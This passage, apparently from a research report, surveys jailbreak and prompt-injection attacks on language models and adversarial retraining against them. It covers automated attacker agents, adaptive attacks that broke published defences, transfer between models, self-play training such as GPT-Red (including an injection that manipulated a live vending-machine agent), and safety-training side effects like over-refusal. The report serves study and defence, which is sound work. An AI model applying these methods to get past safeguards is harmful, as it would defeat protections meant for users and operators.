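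Some of that gain could be overfitting, because the agent had practised on the same requests and models used to measure it. Ma and colleagues therefore froze the attacks and tested the best of them on 50 new requests and seven models, including three the agent had never attacked. On those three models, the best new and revised attacks succeeded on 64.6% of requests, compared with 37.5% for the best original ones. Success also varied widely between models. One new attack that had scored 96.5% in development worked on only 12% of requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

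Parts of failed attacks were useful too. One combination averaged a 36.5% success rate in development, well below the better of the two attacks it combined, and the system dropped it. The agent later reused part of it in another combination, which succeeded on all 50 requests to all four development targets. A low success rate for one method is therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed the weakness it exploits.

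In the last test, the agent could choose among the attacks and adapt them, with at most ten queries per request. It jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on 100% of the 50 requests, Claude Sonnet 5 on 92% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 80%. An attempt counted as a jailbreak if any reply received the top score for harm. Across the three models, the agent found an average of 2.6 different attacks that worked on each request, so a patch that stopped one would often have left another that still worked.

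The result for Sol may partly reflect the agent's practice on Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family. Ma and colleagues suggest that the two may share vulnerabilities. The agent had not practised on another Claude or Gemini model before attacking those targets. The comparison also limits only the number of queries to the target, not the computing the agent used to prepare them.

Ma and colleagues do not specify which outer defences were active. In three sample runs of ten queries each, a content filter blocked one query to Claude and five to Gemini, but none to Sol, so at least some filtering was on for two of the models. However, the filters that their developers describe have a narrow purpose. OpenAI says that Sol's newest classifiers focus on sensitive domains, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes real-time classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.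 The sample requests concerned drug use, an improvised gun and sexual coercion at work. The success rates therefore mostly measure how well the models refuse such requests, and are weak evidence of whether an attacker could get past every layer of defence to obtain help with a biological weapon.

Some of the results are encouraging for developers. Luna resisted the revised methods better than the other development targets. When Ma and colleagues sorted the methods into ten categories, the highest category average for success against Luna was 36.4%, compared with 86% against GPT-OSS 120B. They also broke the 65 attacks the system kept into 364 components. Most components appeared in only one attack, but the most common appeared in 35. Training a model to resist that component could weaken more than half of the attacks, at least until the agent found a substitute.

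### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a patch on attacks that already exist. This is a weak test, because a new defence often works against attacks that nobody designed to beat it. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) states the problem in terms of a success rate for the defender:

defence success rate against attack A = probability that the reply to a prompt from A is safe

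The strength of a defence is measured by its result against the best attack, so its result against any one attack is only an upper bound. If a model blocks 98% of one set of attacks and 4% of another, its defence is at most 4% effective against someone who can use both.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, each with a method chosen and tuned for it. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The new attacks used gradients calculated from the target's weights, reinforcement learning, or an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising prompts. All three repeatedly try an attack and score the result, as PAIR and TAP do, but with much more computing power. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a red-teaming competition.

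| Kind of defence | Defence | What it should stop | Test cases broken after the attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Injections | Above 95% for each |
| Protective instructions | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Injections | 100% |
| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | Injections | 96% |
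| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injections | Above 90% for each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | Injections | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Injections | 100% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Injections | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Three defences in the table train on attacks, which makes them the most relevant to retraining. Meta SecAlign let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed test set, but the adaptive search raised that to 96%. Its developers had trained the model to resist the attacks they had, but those attacks exposed only part of the weakness. In most of Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks on the three defences, their attacker imitated instructions from the system itself, which suggests that all three had left the same weakness open.

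Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human testers together succeeded in all of them. A developer who trains a model only on an automated attacker's output may therefore miss attacks that people would think of.

These results do not show that the defences were useless. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing and access to the detectors' confidence scores, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. In such a test, attacks could still succeed 100% of the time against a defence that made them take a hundred times more effort. They also attacked the 12 defences mainly one at a time, and only two were meant for jailbreaks.

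The results also don't rule out better training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign all relied on attack examples prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on prepared attacks also failed quickly in earlier research on image recognition. Models did become resistant when developers computed new attacks against them at every training step, but only to the kinds of attack the developers used. Training a language model against an attacker model applies the same idea to text.

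### Weaknesses that models share

A jailbreak developed on one model can also work on another, as the Carnegie Mellon strings did in 2023. Researchers say that such an attack transfers, and *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites other cases of transfer from open-weight models to closed ones. An attacker can therefore do most of the searching where the target's developer cannot see it.

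A jailbreak computed on one model does not reliably work on another. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) tested GCG strings computed on Llama 2 7B against six other models. The strings worked best on GPT-3.5 and failed completely on GPT-4 and even on Llama 2 13B, a larger model from the same family.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied how to predict whether a jailbreak that works on one model will work on a second. They applied 33 attack methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on the first model was the average score of its ten replies. It counted as a success on the second model if at least one reply scored above 0.5. A prompt with one reply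 scored 1 and nine scored 0 would count as a success, but its strength would be only 0.1.

They measured how similar two models were with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly in its internal calculations. They then compared these neighbours across the two models:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

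If 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, each prompt has 50 shared neighbours out of 150 distinct ones, so the similarity is one third.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar models, but they never transferred weakly between very similar ones. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

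Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and included some of the first model's own earlier refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator transferred better to the model it had imitated. All the models were open-weight, but the training needed only ordinary answers from the imitated model. Anyone can collect such answers from a closed chatbot, so an attacker could probably use them to build a better stand-in for it.

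The researchers conclude that the weakness comes partly from how models represent text, and not only from safety training that covers too few kinds of input. This view is supported by the fact that the imitator was not trained on the other model's refusals, so it could not have directly copied the gaps in that model's safety training. But imitation training changes many things about a model at once, so the experiment does not establish which change made the attacks transfer.

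Methods seem to transfer more widely than prompts. The *Claudini* algorithms carried over to new models, and several of RedDarwin's attacks worked on models from developers that the agent had never targeted. When one company patches a prompt, the other companies' models don't change. An attacker can keep improving the method on those models and later try a new version on the patched one.

### A proof that long enough prompts exist

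The results so far concern particular models and defences. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that the problem is more general. They prove that if a model keeps any tendency to behave badly, however small, some prompt can bring it out. The proof rests on five premises:

1. Every sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for a given behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it would write.
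2. The model is a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊), so that P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. The share α is small but greater than zero.
3. The badly behaved part stays bad. After any prompt at all, its average score is no higher than some negative number γ.
4. The two parts stay distinguishable. However much of the text has gone before, the next sentence from P₋ still favours P₋ over P₊ by at least β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
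5. The model's weights are fixed while people use it, and the attacker can make the prompt as long as necessary.

Premise 2 treats the model rather like a reader trying to work out which of two authors wrote an anonymous text. At first the reader is almost sure that it was P₊. If the text sounds like P₋, each new sentence makes P₋ more likely, and a model that expects P₋ to be the author will continue in the same style. After a prompt of n sentences taken from P₋, the odds are roughly

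odds of P₋ to P₊ = α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

The first factor may be tiny, but the second grows exponentially with every sentence, so P₋ eventually dominates. Wolf and colleagues show that the average score comes within ε of γ, or below it, with a prompt of length

n = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

If α is about two in a billion, so that log(1/α) is 20, and β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of 4.7 sentences. If further training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the length rises only to 6.1 sentences. If α were zero, the required length would be infinite, so the theorem does not apply to a model that has lost the behaviour completely.

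Wolf and colleagues extend the argument to other defences, with some further assumptions. A fixed protective prompt increases the length of the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the length of the protective prompt. Choosing the best-behaved of many sampled replies adds only the logarithm of their number, divided by β, so choosing among 100 replies would add about one sentence in this example. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more in total. This fits the increasingly firm refusals that Owiredu-Ashley observed.

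### Whether the premises fit real models

A real model is a single network with no separate good and bad authors inside it. Premise 2 still assumes little by itself, because anyone can write a probability distribution as a mixture in many ways. The strong claims are that the bad part stays bad after every prompt and that the difference between the parts never shrinks. If the difference shrinks as the text gets longer, the required prompt can be much longer than the formula gives.

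Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the idea with stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show the bad side of a behaviour, had it write text, and fed that text to the normal chat model. The chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. From such tests on Llama models, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20.

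The experiments tested agreeableness and hostility to immigration. The prompt in the proof consists of text that P₋ would write, which is easy to produce for a bad attitude because the attacker only has to write a few disagreeable sentences. But someone who could already write several sentences of accurate instructions for a weapon would have less need of the model. Real jailbreaks for dangerous instructions must work in some other way, perhaps by making the model generally compliant, and the experiments do not test that.

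The theorem also guarantees less than its title might suggest. It covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long and correct answer. The proof shows how to construct the prompt, but this requires text from P₋ or a good imitation of it. An attacker with only black-box access may have to search for a long time.

The conclusion changes under other assumptions. *Mission Impossible* (2024) assumes an attacker who can shift the model's output only a limited distance towards harmful replies. A model whose normal output lies further than that from the harmful region would be safe from such an attacker, so it would make sense to keep training until the margin was wide enough. Experiments are needed to find out how far real attackers can shift a model. Theory has not settled the matter since, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) still describes the theoretical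 limits of alignment methods as "largely unaddressed".

Even if all five premises hold, developers can limit the length of prompts, which Wolf and colleagues mention as a possible guardrail. They can also try to remove the dangerous knowledge altogether, which would bring α to zero for that behaviour. Or they can add defences outside the model, such as filters that screen the answer, though filters have limits too.

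The formula also suggests that retraining would do better to lower β than to make bad behaviour rarer. In the example above, doubling log(1/α) would mean reducing α from two in a billion to about four in a billion billion. Halving β would lengthen the prompt needed by at least as much. To lower β, developers would have to train the model to treat text in a user's message as weaker evidence of how it should behave. Current training may do the opposite. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the pretrained one, and they conjecture that learning to refuse makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

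## Training a model against an attacker model

Nasr and colleagues broke three defences that relied on training with attacks prepared in advance. A developer can instead keep an attacker model running throughout training, so that it looks for new attacks whenever the target learns to resist the old ones. This method is the strongest case for retraining, because better automated attacks also provide better training data. A developer who finds a jailbreak before release gains more from it than a user who gets one request answered, because the developer can train on it and have the attacker model write hundreds more like it.

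Several teams have tried training a model against an attacker model since Perez and colleagues suggested it in 2022, and in 2026 OpenAI did it on a scale that only a few companies could afford.

### A game with two players

In self-play, a model trains by playing a game against itself or against other models that are learning at the same time. Here the players are the attacker and the target, which researchers usually call the defender, and training updates the weights of both.

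Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a system called Self-RedTeam in which one model plays both sides. Each round starts with a seed, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. The model rewrites the seed as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A classifier decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender's reward from the game is

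R = ±h ± f

The sign of h is plus if the reply is harmless. The sign of f is plus if the defender refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one. The attacker gets −R, so the game is zero-sum, and whatever one side gains the other loses. With h and f both set to 1, the possible results are as follows.

| Rewritten request | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
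| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything gets +2 for harmful requests but 0 for harmless ones, so it does worse than a defender that can tell them apart. When the seed is harmless, the attacker does best by making the request look suspicious enough to provoke a refusal. A separate reward for keeping the seed's intent discourages the attacker from turning harmless requests into harmful ones or the reverse.

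Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler version of the game, in which a plain refusal scores 0 and an unsafe reply scores less than 0. They show that no prompt gets an unsafe reply at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so at equilibrium it must score at least 0 on average. If any prompt brought its score below 0, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, which cannot happen at an equilibrium.

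The theorem guarantees only that, at equilibrium, the judge will score the model's responses as safe, and a model that refused every request would also meet this guarantee. More importantly, nobody has shown that training a language model this way reaches an equilibrium. Wolf and colleagues proved that long enough prompts can bring out misbehavior in models that keep some tendency toward it. This does not contradict the theorem, because an attacker could still gain by finding such a prompt, so these models are not at equilibrium.

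Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but the finished chatbot has also been trained to write attacks. Liu and colleagues consider this a minimal risk. They also found that their model sometimes refused to write attacks, which makes it safer but less useful for training the defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a system that gives the attacker and the defender separate weights and rewards.

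Joint training can also fail if one side becomes too strong for the other, because an attacker that always loses has no successes to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* therefore trains the attacker alone first, to keep the defender from dominating.

### Why a fixed attacker teaches too little

If an attacker only uses role play, the defender soon learns to refuse all of its prompts. Every refusal then earns the same reward, so under GRPO the defender learns almost nothing more. It has not been trained against encoded text or persuasion, and it may simply have learned to reject role play, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done. In self-play, the attacker stops earning rewards for role play once the defender refuses it, so it has to try other attacks, and the defender keeps learning.

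Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed target. The attacker wrote similar prompts whatever the seed, and only about half of its rewrites kept the seed's intent. Attacks from self-play were 21.8% more diverse in meaning.

The researchers also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. It soon resisted nearly all of them, but it usually did worse than the self-play model on jailbreaks from other collections. Both models started from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that no longer refused harmful requests, and their training included some ordinary fine-tuning to preserve their conversational skills. The table gives the share of attack prompts that succeeded against each model, with Meta's official version for comparison.

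| Test set | Official Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 43.2% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 22.3% | 25.1% | 13.8% |
| DAN | 53.3% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

The paper's abstract gives a larger improvement of 65.5% on WildJailbreak, but that figure compares a model trained with self-play and ordinary fine-tuning to one trained on fixed attacks without the fine-tuning. When both models had the fine-tuning, self-play cut the attack success rate by 44% compared with fixed attacks. The reduction was similar on WildGuardTest but only 12% on DAN. WildJailbreak is the test closest to the training data, because the training seeds came from another part of the same dataset.

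Some of the improvement may also come from greater caution in general. The self-play model answered 80.6% of harmless requests written to look like attacks, compared with 89.4% for the model trained on fixed attacks. These tests also all use fixed prompts, so they do not measure how the model would do against an attacker that reads its refusals and tries again.

### When the attacker trains again

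In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model and a target model against each other in rounds, then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target. Both models were built on Llama 3 8B, and the target began with no safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts and a classifier marked the target's replies as safe or unsafe. The team then trained the attacker to prefer prompts that had drawn unsafe replies and the target to prefer its own safe replies. This table gives the share of attacks that drew an unsafe reply.

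| | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 54.89% | 16.44% | 6.33% | 3.12% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.21% | 59.02% | 14.55% | 7.08% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91.28% | 90.55% | 51.47% | 24.92% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.17% | 97.06% | 92.93% | 73.97% |

Three rounds of training cut the success rate of the original attacker's prompts from 55% to 3%. But the newest attacker still succeeded against the final target 74% of the time, more than the original attacker achieved against a target with no safety training. The target therefore made no progress against attackers trained for as many rounds as it was, which a test using only the original attacker's prompts would not show.

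The contest was somewhat uneven because the attacker trained on about 4,800 pairs of examples in each round, while the target trained on 2,000 safety pairs mixed with a larger number of ordinary ones. The experiment was also very short, at three rounds, and a target that trains continuously has less time to fall behind. Still, the experiment shows that the result of adversarial training depends heavily on whether the attacker in the test has had a chance to respond.

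Resistance can carry over to other kinds of attack. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker without showing it any known jailbreaks. It was told only to rewrite a request while keeping the meaning, and it learned the rest from rewards. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 800 rewrites that had worked against it. After reinforcement learning alone, the model refused 48% of them. To make the refusals more reliable, the team sampled many replies to each rewrite, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the model on those, along with ordinary helpful answers.

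Across five held-out attacks (PAIR, TAP, a genetic search called AutoDAN, a set of persuasion techniques, and translation into rare languages), the model's average StrongREJECT score, which measures how specific and convincing the harmful answers are, fell by 43.2%. An otherwise identical model trained on a single known family of attacks did not show this general improvement, so the variety of the training attacks seems to have mattered.

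The improvement was smaller against PAIR, which adapts by rewriting its prompts after each refusal. Its score fell by only 20% to 28%. Translation attacks became slightly more effective on one of the two sets of requests, and 27.8% of a set of human-written role-play jailbreaks still worked. These results come from a single cycle of training, in which the attacker has no chance to respond to the improved model.

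### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red mainly attacks agents, models that browse the web, read email or write code for a user. OpenAI took tasks that it already used to train its models and let the attacker change one part of what the defender reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. This gave it a very large number of realistic scenarios. OpenAI's paper describes each round of training in seven steps:

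1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and studies the results. When it is satisfied, it submits one attack, and the program discards the trials.
4. The program checks that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns 0.
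5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues with its task from that point.
6. The program calculates the rewards. The attacker earns its reward by reaching its goal, and the defender by resisting the attack and completing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Unlike in Self-RedTeam, the attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. A defender that stopped work whenever it read something suspicious would block the attack but fail its own task, so its reward favors ignoring the injection and continuing the task.

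In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, as in the work of Perez and colleagues. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders that resisted different attacks, so that it had to probe each one for weaknesses. In one demonstration, the team trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, so the attacker had adapted its attacks to each defender.

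OpenAI also compared three attackers for training a smaller GPT-5 model to resist direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Two of the attackers had fixed weights. One of these wrote its attacks without testing them, while the other could try drafts on the defender first. The third attacker learned through self-play, and the defender trained against it improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests at the end. OpenAI changed only the attacker, so this is better evidence for self-play than any comparison between released models.

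For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much compute as it had recently spent training a production model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. It must have cost far more than the few thousand dollars per round estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, although OpenAI can use the attacker on more than one model.

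### GPT-Red against human testers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by rebuilding the scenarios from a 2025 competition in which the testers had tried to plant injections. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

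Much of the difference probably comes from being able to test drafts of an attack. GPT-5.5, without any special training, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack with no access to the target. It did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still with the same access. OpenAI warns that people may think of scenarios and types of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people had beaten the automated search.

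GPT-Red also succeeded outside the simulations, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents, offer a new item worth more than $100 for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists injections

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 therefore took no part in the self-play and trained against a fixed attacker, though that attacker was far stronger and more varied than those in the earlier experiments.

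OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's injections by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out for testing one set of tasks from each domain, such as web search, and the entire domain of coding agents. The results below come from these and other OpenAI tests. The figures for GPT-Red's direct and indirect attacks are in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

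| Attacks | Relation to the training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacker, similar tasks | About 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | Same attacker, new scenarios | 3.77% of attempts succeeded on Sol, the largest version |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and the held-out tasks and domain | Same attacker, held-out attacks or tasks | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
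| Injections from the 2025 competition | Written by people | None succeeded |

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct injection attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of them, compared with only 5.2% for the earlier GPT-5.1. The results on held-out attacks are weaker but still encouraging, since OpenAI picked many of those attacks for how well they worked on other models.

In all but one of these tests, however, the attacks came from the model that had supplied the training data. The exception used old attacks from the human competition, which nobody had adapted to GPT-5.6. The most demanding test would use a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself, but OpenAI's paper does not report one. In the contest run by Diao and colleagues, the final target let through 25% of attacks from the attacker it had last trained on, but 74% from that attacker's successor. GPT-5.6 had much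 more training, so it may lose much less of its resistance against a new attacker, but its success against GPT-Red does not show whether it would.

The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI did not publish results for a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without it, and the models changed in many other ways between versions. The paper says earlier versions of GPT-Red were used in training from GPT-5.2 onward, but the announcement says from GPT-5.3. The difference matters because the GPT-5.6 system card reports that resistance to known injections through connected services such as email rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2. If the announcement is right, GPT-Red did not cause that increase.

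On a harder set of injections, delivered through web search and other tools, the score rose more gradually, from 56.8% for GPT-5.2 to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to both documents, these later models' training included attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors, so these gains are easier to credit to the method.

### What a 0.05% failure rate means

An attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.05% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

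1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

The attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of success. At the 3.77% rate for indirect injections, 18 attempts would be enough.

Real attempts are not independent. Successes may be concentrated in a few scenarios, as with jailbreaks. If 5% of attempts succeed in 1% of scenarios and none succeed in the rest, the average success rate is still 0.05%, but 1,000 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario would produce at least one success only about 1% of the time. Repeating the same attack also helps the attacker less than the formula predicts, because the model will tend to respond the same way. A malicious web page, for example, shows the same text to every agent that reads it, so it may fool most agents of one type or almost none.

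An attacker who can read the replies can also use them to improve the next attempt, and an attack that has worked once will probably work again, so the second success may come much sooner than the first. OpenAI's 0.05% success rate counts every query to the defender as an attempt, including GPT-Red's early drafts, so the finished attacks may succeed more often. But the tests leave out the company's other safeguards, and a company that notices hundreds of failed attacks can close the account.

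### Whether the resistance extends to jailbreaks

GPT-Red's training included jailbreaks. The attacker steered a conversation towards forbidden help, and a rubric scored how close the defender's reply came to the most harmful answer possible. To prevent cheating, the program rejected prompts that already contained the forbidden content or did not look like something a real user would write. But OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images. The attacks OpenAI describes adding to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections.

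GPT-5.6's jailbreak results are much less impressive. OpenAI tests its models, without their outer safeguards, against attackers that adapt over a multi-turn conversation. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the versions released in August were also comparable to their predecessors. On a set of severe biology requests, the share of safe replies fell slightly, from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for Sol.

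OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After further fixes, the same jailbreak let the attacker complete none.

This did not stop other jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of its pre-launch tests, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which ordinary attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. After the launch, RedDarwin jailbroke Sol on all 50 test requests.

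These failures suggest that learning to resist injections does little to help a model resist jailbreaks. One reason may be that success is harder to score for jailbreaks. A program can often check whether a model ignored an instruction hidden in a web page and finished the user's task. Training against jailbreaks depends instead on a judge's rating of how harmful the answer was. An attacker can exploit the judge's mistakes, and a defender can raise its reward by refusing too often.

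GPT-5.6 is not a fair test of self-play against jailbreaks, so the failures do not show that self-play cannot work against them. OpenAI concentrated on injections, and GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so comparing the two models measures only what the latest version added. The institute's tests and the automated search also involved the whole system, including its classifiers, and it is hard to tell from a jailbreak that gets past all of it which part of the training failed.

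The best direct evidence on jailbreaks still comes from the experiments by Liu and colleagues and Markasserithodi and colleagues. Both groups trained a model with 8 billion parameters on single prompts and found that it resisted attacks from outside the training better, though not completely. Nobody has yet published a jailbreak experiment on the scale of GPT-Red, though OpenAI plans to extend its training to more jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks.

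## Side effects, delays and copies that an update cannot reach

Adversarial training produces a new set of weights. The developer then has to find out what else the training changed, release the new weights and get them to the people who use the model. Retraining can fail at any of these steps, even if the new model resists jailbreaks.

### Why a fix can change other behaviour

A language model uses the same weights to decline a request for a weapon, translate a letter and solve an equation. Training it on one of these tasks can therefore change how it does the others.

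Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is smaller when the model does better on the training examples. A program calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and then moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction. Let gₛ be the gradient for the safety examples, gₒ the gradient for some other task and η the size of the step. One step of safety training changes the loss on the other task by roughly

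−η × (gₛ · gₒ)

The dot between the gradients means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is negative, the loss on the other task rises, so the model gets worse at it.

If a model has only two weights, and gₛ is (2, 1), gₒ is (−1, 1) and η is 0.1, the sum is −2 + 1 = −1, so the step lowers the safety loss by 0.5 but raises the other loss by 0.1. If the developer trains on both kinds of example at once, the combined gradient is (1, 2), and the step lowers the safety loss by only 0.4 but also lowers the other loss by 0.1. This protects only the tasks that someone thought to include, and a chatbot has too many uses to include them all.

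*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a more specific cause for over-refusal. Harmful requests contain many harmless words, and training teaches the model to associate those words with refusal too. "Drop" and "execute", for example, are everyday terms in database work but also appear in requests for help with an attack. The paper proposes extracting the harmless parts of the harmful examples and building harmless requests around them. In a test on Llama 2, adding a general collection of instructions to the safety data sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. Adding the matched requests instead kept such refusals much lower and still made the model safer. This may partly explain why Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had no success mixing ordinary examples into their $20 fine-tunes.

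### Over-refusal and lost ability

Ordinary safety fine-tuning can make over-refusal much worse. *UpSafe°C* (2025) measured this with OR-Bench Hard, a set of harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. The original model refused 26.2% of them outright, and the fine-tuned model refused 39.9%. On a second set, the rate rose from 2.9% to 12.2%. The paper's own method lowered outright refusals on OR-Bench Hard to 30.1%, but partial refusals rose to 9.7%. Counting both kinds, the model trained with that method refused almost as often as the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

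A typical safety training example contains a refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. To reduce over-refusal, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on the explanation alone. These models refused fewer harmless requests, did as well on general tasks, and were about as safe on several collections of jailbreaks.

Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this loss, called the safety tax, as

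safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

where J is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is its weights before safety training and θ is its weights afterwards. If J does not fall, there is no tax.

*Safety Tax* (2025) measured a large side effect of retraining. Training models to reason had weakened their refusals, and the researchers tried to restore them with a short round of safety training. When they used a dataset of direct refusals, average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 15.2 points for one model and 14.6 for another. A dataset called SafeChain reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

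Much of this loss may come from the choice of training text. Another model or a person usually writes the safety examples, so the target learns to imitate an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote the examples to resemble the target's own text. Compared with plain fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one dataset and 21.2% with another, and the models stayed as safe. Reasoning suffered more when the training text was further from the model's own. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the remedies available at the time still left a slight loss.

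These experiments mostly used small or medium-sized open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card lists biology scores for several versions of GPT-5, a commercial product, tested without outside filters.

| Model | Safe replies to severe requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

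Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the model became safer but refused twice as many harmless requests. A biologist using GPT-5.4 might have had to put up with needless refusals until GPT-5.5, which refused far fewer harmless requests and kept nearly all of the safety. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, where earlier models had been weak. Sol's score for handling requests for gory content still fell from 80.0% to 70.8%, though most other categories changed little.

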